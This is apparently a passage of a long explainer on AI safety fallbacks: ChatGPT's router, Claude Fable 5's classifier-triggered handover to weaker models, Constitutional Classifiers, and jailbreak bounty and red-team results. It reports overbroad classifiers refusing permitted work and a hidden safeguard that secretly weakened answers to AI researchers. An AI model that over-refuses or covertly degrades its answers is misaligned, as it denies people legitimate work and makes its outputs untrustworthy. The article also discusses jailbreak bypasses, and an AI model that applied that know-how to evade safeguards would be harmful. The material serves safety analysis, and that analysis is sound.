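The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An incorrect summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in later conversations, and the user might not know why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. It has not published a similar comparison for the router.

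### Outside tests

Independent researchers have mostly tested OpenAI's models in simulated crises without the router. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used 2,160 scenarios based on real cases. It rated 76.4% of GPT-5's answers as improving the situation at the first stage of a crisis, and 93.0% at the fourth. The model did worst when the signs were still mild, which is also when a router triggered by acute distress is least likely to switch models.

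OpenAI's own safety tests have a similar gap. For an August 2026 update, OpenAI tested its models' mental-health safety at their lowest reasoning setting, because most people use them that way. The results show only how the default model behaves when no switch occurs.

Tests run through the chatbot itself can include any switching between models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) had a language model play vulnerable users and recorded the answers from deployed chatbots. When a simulated teenage girl wrote that she was tired of everything, GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in its first answer. GPT-5.5's rate of serious harm was still 10–23%, compared with 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates describe the whole product, so they cannot show whether switching models helped.

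Another October 2026 test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, examined a different fallback, in which ChatGPT alerts a parent. It used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. Some protections worked; for example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

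Fowler (2026), who works with the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that individual tests lasted 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour. The missing alerts could mean that ChatGPT failed to detect the danger, or that it detected it but required stronger evidence before contacting a parent. A higher threshold would be understandable, because a false alarm to a parent reveals a private conversation, while a false alarm in the router only changes which model answers.

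## Claude Fable 5: handing flagged requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, hands a request to a less capable Claude model when a classifier flags it as dangerous. ChatGPT's router, by contrast, sent sensitive messages to a model that OpenAI expected to answer them better.

Fable 5 was the first model of its class that Anthropic offered to the public. Anthropic had released its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

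### What the classifiers look for

At launch, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas:

- Cybersecurity. They cover the exploitation of software flaws and the other stages of an attack, such as moving from one machine to the next.
- Biology and chemistry. They flag most requests in these fields, because Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough.
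- Distillation. This means collecting a model's answers in order to train a copy of its abilities.

Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations, lacks some of these safeguards.

Fable 5 also restricted help with developing advanced AI models, at first without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company quickly replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. While the limit was hidden, a researcher whose results got worse could not have known whether the experiment or the safeguard was the cause.

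Cybersecurity is hard to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In a later post, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
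| Benign | Debugging, or installing security patches | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through. If someone gets slightly past the classifier, they will probably reach only material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which also causes more false positives.

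Biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of researchers who have to produce a dangerous compound to study a treatment for the disease it causes.

### Why a weaker model makes the answer safer

Fable 5 is a risk mainly because it can do things that other available tools cannot. If Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request instead, an attacker gets only what they could have got by asking Opus 4.8 directly, and a legitimate user still gets an answer rather than a refusal.

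The argument depends on the classifier flagging the request. If it flags a share d of dangerous requests, the expected harm per request is

H = (1 − d)·H₁ + d·H₂

where H₁ is the harm from the main model's answer and H₂ the harm from the fallback's. Suppose Fable 5 would complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and Opus 4.8 would complete 10. With a classifier that catches 99% of them, about 10.5 tasks succeed, and 9.9 of those come from the fallback. With one that catches 90%, 15 succeed. If the application refused flagged requests outright, the totals would be 0.6 and 6.

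When the classifier works well, most successful attacks run on the fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This is not a design fault as long as the fallback, Opus 4.8, is available to everyone anyway, but it means that Anthropic has to judge the fallback model's safety separately.

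The fallback model has to lack the dangerous ability, but it doesn't have to be weaker at everything. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 61 on a broad index of AI ability, while Fable 5, with its fallback switched on, scored 60. Anthropic had intentionally left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training.

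The right response to a flagged request also depends on its subject. Opus 5 has its own classifiers and hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. It answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field than Fable 5.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, which it has documented in more detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is less useful to an amateur, who would need help with many steps.

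They built the classifiers as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemistry, school lessons are permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each subject.
3. Software varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak styles.
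4. They trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. Without a list of permitted subjects, the classifiers learn to flag anything that mentions chemicals, so that list matters as much as the list of restricted subjects. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the lists and generate new training data.

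Anthropic tested two versions. The first was a prototype that refused many harmless requests. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000, and asked them to get answers to ten dangerous questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

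The second version was practical enough to use. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same result as a fall in successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also reports that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme, which had not happened with the prototype.

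### The 2026 successor

The first generation of classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately, and some attacks looked harmless in both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that needs little compute.

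That first stage is a probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

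A single odd word can produce a high total, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. It also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. When the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier therefore reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z₁ + 0.45·z₂

where z₁ is the probe's score and z₂ the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, so the classifier's confidence that the exchange is harmless outweighs the probe's alarm.

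Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, which is fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on. As at DoorDash, many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage.

| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% succeeded, down from 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
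| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None in 1,736 hours |

The attack results are not comparable because the 4.4% comes from a fixed set of automated attacks, while the newer figure counts methods that people discovered. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a method that gets more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

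The paper does use the same measure for four designs:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

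The cost saving is large and clear, but the evidence for better security is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be luck. The designs also guarded different models and were tested with different rewards and questions.

The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement. In this comparison, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

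Combining a probe with a classifier probably helps. On saved attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. This fits Yang's results for text patterns paired with a language model.

### One flagged request

Suppose a security consultant uses an application built on Fable 5 and asks for help breaking into a client's test server, with the client's permission. The classifier cannot confirm the permission. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the application receives:

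1. The application sends the request to Fable 5.
2. A classifier declines it. The API returns a refusal with HTTP status 200, the category "cyber" and no answer text.
3. If the developer has set the option "fallbacks" to "default", the API doesn't stop there. It sends the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, within the same call.
4. The response names the model that answered, for example Opus 4.8. A marker shows where one model handed over to the other, and the usage record lists both attempts.
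5. The consultant asks a follow-up question. For about an hour, the API sends later turns of that conversation straight to Opus 4.8.

The retry is optional. Developers can name up to three permitted fallback models, in order, or write the retry themselves. If they write it themselves, a refusal comes with a token, valid for five minutes, that refunds the extra cost of having a second model process the conversation from the start.

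ChatGPT's router judged each message separately, but Anthropic keeps the conversation on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, because the flagged text is still in it and Fable 5 would probably decline again on every turn. Harmless follow-ups therefore also go to Opus 4.8. The routing is not guaranteed to last the hour, so the application has to work even if Fable 5 answers the next turn.

These later turns have no handover marker because no model declined them, so a developer who counts markers will undercount the answers from Opus 4.8. The model name in the response is correct with or without a marker.

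A classifier can also stop an answer after Fable 5 has begun writing it. If the application is showing the answer as it arrives, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already on the screen. Otherwise the API discards the partial answer, and Opus 4.8 answers from the beginning. Either way, Opus 4.8 normally cannot read Fable 5's earlier reasoning, so in a long task it must work from the visible conversation.

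Each refusal usually names one of five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Charged if declined before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible help with cyberattacks | No |
| bio | Possible help with biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

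Anthropic charges for some refusals so that large-scale attempts at evasion cost more. It charges only where it has measured few false positives, which suggests that the cyber classifier still produces more of them.

### When the fallback does not run

Because a refusal returns status 200, ordinary error monitoring misses it. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to send an alert when the two counts diverge. If an application records 500 refusals in a day and 430 fallback answers, about 70 users probably got no answer.

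Refusals can distort tests as well. A refused task typically scores zero, just as a failed one does, according to the guide to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for evaluating models. A company could therefore mistake a refusal by Fable 5 for a lack of ability. Inspect has a setting that turns refusals into errors and another that switches on the fallback. It also records which model gave each answer.

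Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. One is reasoning_extraction, which developers can trigger by accident. Many prompts ask for a JSON answer with a "reasoning" field, which may trigger it if the prompt asks the model to copy out its thinking. Retrying does not help. Anthropic recommends changing the prompt to ask for a short explanation or the supporting evidence.

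Overload, server faults and rate-limit errors do not trigger this fallback either. The API returns the error as usual, so developers who switch on the refusal fallback still need separate failover for outages.

The fallback model can also be busy. The API then skips the retry and returns Fable 5's refusal, with the name of a model that the application can try directly. The fallback needs capacity for more than the refused requests, because later turns in those conversations go to it too. If 20 conversations a minute switch to Opus 4.8 and each continues for five more turns, Opus 4.8 receives about 120 requests a minute. If it has capacity for only 20, most of those users could get refusals or return to Fable 5. This would happen only at busy times, so the cause would be hard to find.

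Other gaps come from the application's own code. The setting applies to a single request, so an agent that starts helper agents has to set it for each of them. A retry handler that resends a request without the setting removes the fallback from the requests most likely to need it. The automatic version is also unavailable for batches, which are groups of requests submitted for later processing, and on several cloud platforms. Developers there have to use Anthropic's client library or write their own retry.

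### What the safety tests measured

Before launch, Anthropic ran a set of cyberattack evaluations on Fable 5, setting the model to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on any of the evaluations. This result shows that the classifiers caught these tasks, but not how far the public version would have got with Opus 4.8 answering. Anthropic also did not try to evade the classifiers, which a real attacker would do.

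Three other tests did include evasion:

- An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none.
- An automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short task and could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.
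- In a bounty programme, participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic reported at the launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. The company wrote that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It said it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

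Partial progress by specialists in a short time may be more informative than 1,000 hours without success in a bounty, because a bounty measures how hard the system is to break for the people who take part. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues used two separate classifiers in sequence, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

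Anthropic reported almost all of these results, but did not name the outside partner or publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

### The repaired classifier

The bypass that Amazon researchers reported, which led to the June suspension, was narrow. In one case, the model went beyond identifying vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating a vulnerability. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

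The 99% applies to one known technique, so it gives little information about the next one. It is also a rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic adds that the few that get through may not yield enough detail to help an attacker. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is a reason to look for patterns across requests as well as judging each one. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for this.

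Handing a flagged request to a weaker model protects only against what that model cannot do, so blocking Fable 5 also doesn't necessarily keep the information from the user. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which might give much the same answer.

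Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Amazon's technique would presumably rate at or near the bottom, yet the government had considered it serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that rates such cases low, although it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

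Anthropic intends the classifier to block only the discoveries that other widely available models could not make, so its boundary has to move as those models improve. By December, several public models may be able to find a vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find in June.

### What applies to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has updated Fable twice since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, does too. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the safeguards are the only difference between the two.

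The details of the fallback are less certain because Anthropic's guide to refusals, including its list of permitted fallback models, covers Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2. Developers can request the current list from the API, which is safer than assuming that Opus 4.8 still takes over.

The June test results may not apply to Fable 5.2 either. If its classifiers include a probe like the one in the 2026 paper, Anthropic would have to refit and retest the probe for each new model, because it uses the activations of the model it protects.

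## Claude Fable 5: what the fallback costs users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. It also said the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, because it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner.

An average like this can be low even when the fallback affects a few users heavily. Suppose biologists start 20 of 1,000 sessions. If all 20 fall back, and so do 2% of the other 980, the total is about 40 sessions, or 4%. That is within Anthropic's figure, although no biologist had a whole session with Fable 5.

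Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched models on the first turn of nearly every session, even when the message was "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A likely reason is that the classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists memory, files, web results and content from connected services as material they check. A folder of notes on epidemics could therefore trigger the fallback before the user has asked anything.

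Long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to trigger. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a fallback, a task with 100 steps has a 39% chance of at least one.

### How testers counted the fallback's answers

Companies that test models had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count towards Fable 5's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* compares what they did. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and included the answers from Opus 4.8. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It did the same in September for the next version, Fable 5.1, which had Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

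| Test | Model | Fallback answers included | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

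The overall index barely changed because few of its tasks involve a restricted field. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

Without the fallback, the GPQA score would have been 37.6 points lower, because Fable 5 refused questions that Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. That difference measures the fallback's benefit to users rather than any loss it causes. With the fallback, the score was 93.18%, so even a perfect model could have scored only 6.8 points higher.

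Harder tasks show a larger gap. Vals AI's percentages for Fable 5.1 imply these counts:

| Test | Tasks that used a fallback | Passed with a fallback | Passed by Fable 5.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 32 of 195 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

Some of this gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder. Measuring the effect of the safeguards alone requires running the same tasks on the same model with and without them. Anthropic did this for version 5.1 by testing both Fable and Mythos, which are the same model. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and that Anthropic attributed the difference to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the benchmark doesn't test hacking.

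That gap is larger than Vals AI's results would suggest. In Vals AI's test, only seven tasks failed after a fallback, so replacing the fallback with a perfect model would have added just 2.6 points. Anthropic's runs probably sent more tasks to the fallback, or the fallback did worse on the tasks it received. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* gives the original Fable 5 a fallback rate of about 20.9% on the same benchmark.

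The fallback can also cause a benchmark score to be credited to the wrong model. According to BestHub, Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, and still ranked first. If Opus 4.8 answered all of them, the score measures only Opus 4.8's performance.

### Agents' Last Exam

On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks from a laboratory at UC Berkeley, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, and 22.0% across all tasks.

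These figures should fit the formula for overall quality, Q = (1 − t)·Qp + t·Qf, where t is the share of tasks diverted:

22.0 = (1 − t)·22.8 + t·17.6

This gives t = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. Allowing for rounding, the range is 13% to 17%. But the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would have produced an overall pass rate of 21.0%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives all these numbers without explaining the mismatch. The evaluators may have counted refusals more broadly than switches, or calculated the pass rates on different sets of tasks.

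GPT-5.5's results suggest that the diverted tasks were not simply harder. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself and 24.0% of all tasks, so it did at least as well on the ones that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. Fable 5's lower pass rate on the flagged tasks therefore probably comes mostly from the change of model. If Fable 5 had passed 22.8% of them too, its overall result would have been 0.8 points higher, which is a small difference for the benchmark as a whole. Someone who works only on flagged tasks would lose about five points, or nearly a quarter of the successes.

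Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry, so the evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had produced an answer.

### The stricter classifier of July

Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, so a benchmark score can go out of date without any change to the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the technique reported by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic warned that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

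Mercor, a company that publishes benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 before the suspension and again after its return.

| Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing faults from a running system's data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Agent tasks in a separate benchmark, APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The first two rows make up Mercor's software benchmark. Fable 5's overall score on it fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, still well above the 45.3% for Opus 4.8. Almost all the loss came from diagnosis, which fits Anthropic's warning about debugging. False positives probably caused much of this loss, because Anthropic counts debugging and log analysis among the benign uses its classifiers are not meant to block. Users who said Fable 5 had become less capable were right about the answers they received, but according to paddo, the model's weights had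 not changed.

### The August biology update

Biology had the broadest restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers could therefore use Fable 5 in June, while biologists mostly got Opus 4.8, which they could already use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless questions triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

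In early August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which it had developed as follows:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of permitted and restricted subjects, to describe harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research, meaning research that could also help someone cause harm.

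In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85%. Fable 5 became much more likely to explain a laboratory result, discuss symptoms, teach biology or help a doctor with clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

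The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so the effect on a whole product depends on what its users ask. If biology causes a share b of all fallbacks, the total falls by 0.85·b. The total would fall by 8.5% in a coding tool where biology causes one fallback in ten, and by about 77% in a medical application where it causes nine in ten.

If the new classifier is correctly allowing the requests it now lets through, the first one was so broad that about 85% of its biology fallbacks were unnecessary.

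Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of harmful requests that either version misses, so it is harder to judge whether the change is right. A classifier that "generally" catches them could catch 99% or 90%. False positives can fall because the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or only because it has become more lenient. Anthropic attributes the fall to the classifier telling them apart better, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that more requests get through.

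Anthropic could show how much each explanation contributed by running the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, through both versions and publishing the share each one missed. It published a comparable figure for its 2025 classifiers. The missing figures matter because Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

### Fable 5.1 and the cybersecurity rules

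Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September. According to tbreak, the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5. If Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the stricter July classifier, part of that reduction only reversed July's increase in interventions.

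The same announcement included an 85% cut in interventions on elementary biology and medical questions. This is probably the August update rather than a second cut, since the percentage is the same.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His company benefits when customers use several models, but Vals AI's September results suggest that the complaint was still justified for some work. Three-quarters of the SRE Bench tasks used a fallback even after the rules had changed.

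For security teams, a refusal can do more harm than a weaker answer. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes an incident in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model, which Bianco does not name, refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, but the change delayed its response. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have another model ready. Anthropic's fallback partly meets the need for another model, but Opus has its own safeguards and can refuse the same request.

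### The position under Fable 5.2

Anthropic's help page covers Fable 5.2, which it released in November, along with both earlier versions. It lists what happens to flagged requests in the Claude apps:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| A large fraction of dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
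| Some work on developing advanced AI models, such as designing AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Claude refuses, with no fallback |

The page gives no figures for fallback rates, but it tells users to expect high rates in cybersecurity, even though Fable can help with routine tasks. It does not recommend Fable for professional biology.

As in the API, one flagged message can affect later turns. The app stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. The flagged message may then trigger another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back.

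Users can turn automatic switching off, which ChatGPT's users could not do in 2025. With it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can rewrite the message or send it to a weaker model. The app labels each fallback answer with the name of the model that produced it.

Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its code scanner (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and by November it had expanded its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Vetting applicants reduces false positives more precisely than relaxing a classifier for everyone, because harmless and harmful requests can be identical in dual-use work. It does not help people who have no organisation to vouch for them, or who need an answer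 before Anthropic has approved their application.

### Hidden safeguards against visible ones

All these costs are at least visible to the user. At launch, the safeguard for frontier AI development (building the most advanced models) was not. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by one of three methods:

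- Prompt modification, which changes the instructions the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra or altered weights to change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguard would weaken the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. The real share is probably lower, because companies that develop AI models are likely to be heavy users.

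Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally strong safeguards, although it acknowledges in its revised system card that it is uncertain how severe that risk is. It hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, using each notice to learn whether an attempt has worked. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives (statement in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

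Critics objected to both decisions. Willison disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. WinBuzzer (2026) reports researchers' concern that hidden weakening could distort evaluations, though it wrongly describes the safeguard as a measure against copying the model. Testers can count refusals and label fallback answers, as Vals AI did, but they cannot correct for answers that the safeguard has secretly weakened.

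Hiding the safeguard also made its false positives hard to find, because users could not report an intervention they did not know about. The claim of very few false positives would therefore have depended on Anthropic's own checks. When a fallback is visible, users can report it, and Anthropic can use the reports to correct the classifier.

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, criticized the restriction itself. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that a company that wants to slow AI development should agree not to use its own leading model for frontier research, while letting everyone else use it. Anthropic's safeguard instead limited customers but not Anthropic. Whether that is defensible depends largely on whether Anthropic is right that it would handle the resulting models more safely than its competitors would.

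On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. The restriction remained, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely.

Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). Visible safeguards are still better for most users, because a wrongly flagged researcher gets a competent answer from a named model and can then rephrase the request, use another company's model or complain.

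The fallback seems to have had a limited effect on users by autumn 2026. Anthropic's help page lists frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, although it does not give the rates. In the same month, Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's test of autonomous AI research and development, with 35.03% against 32.10% for Opus 5. That lead would have been unlikely if the safeguard had diverted most of the work to Opus 5.

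## Claude Code: blocking an action, then asking a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its actions have to be checked before they run because some, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo, whereas a support chatbot can correct a bad answer in its next message. Handing the task to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does with flagged requests, would not help, because a weaker model could also delete the database.

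Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite order in *Shall We Approve?*, using a system that ran each command first, showed the agent what had changed and let it undo the changes. Of 682 tasks, 21.2% ended in harm, about the same as with no check (19.7%). Undoing a change on the computer does not help once the agent has sent a password to someone else.

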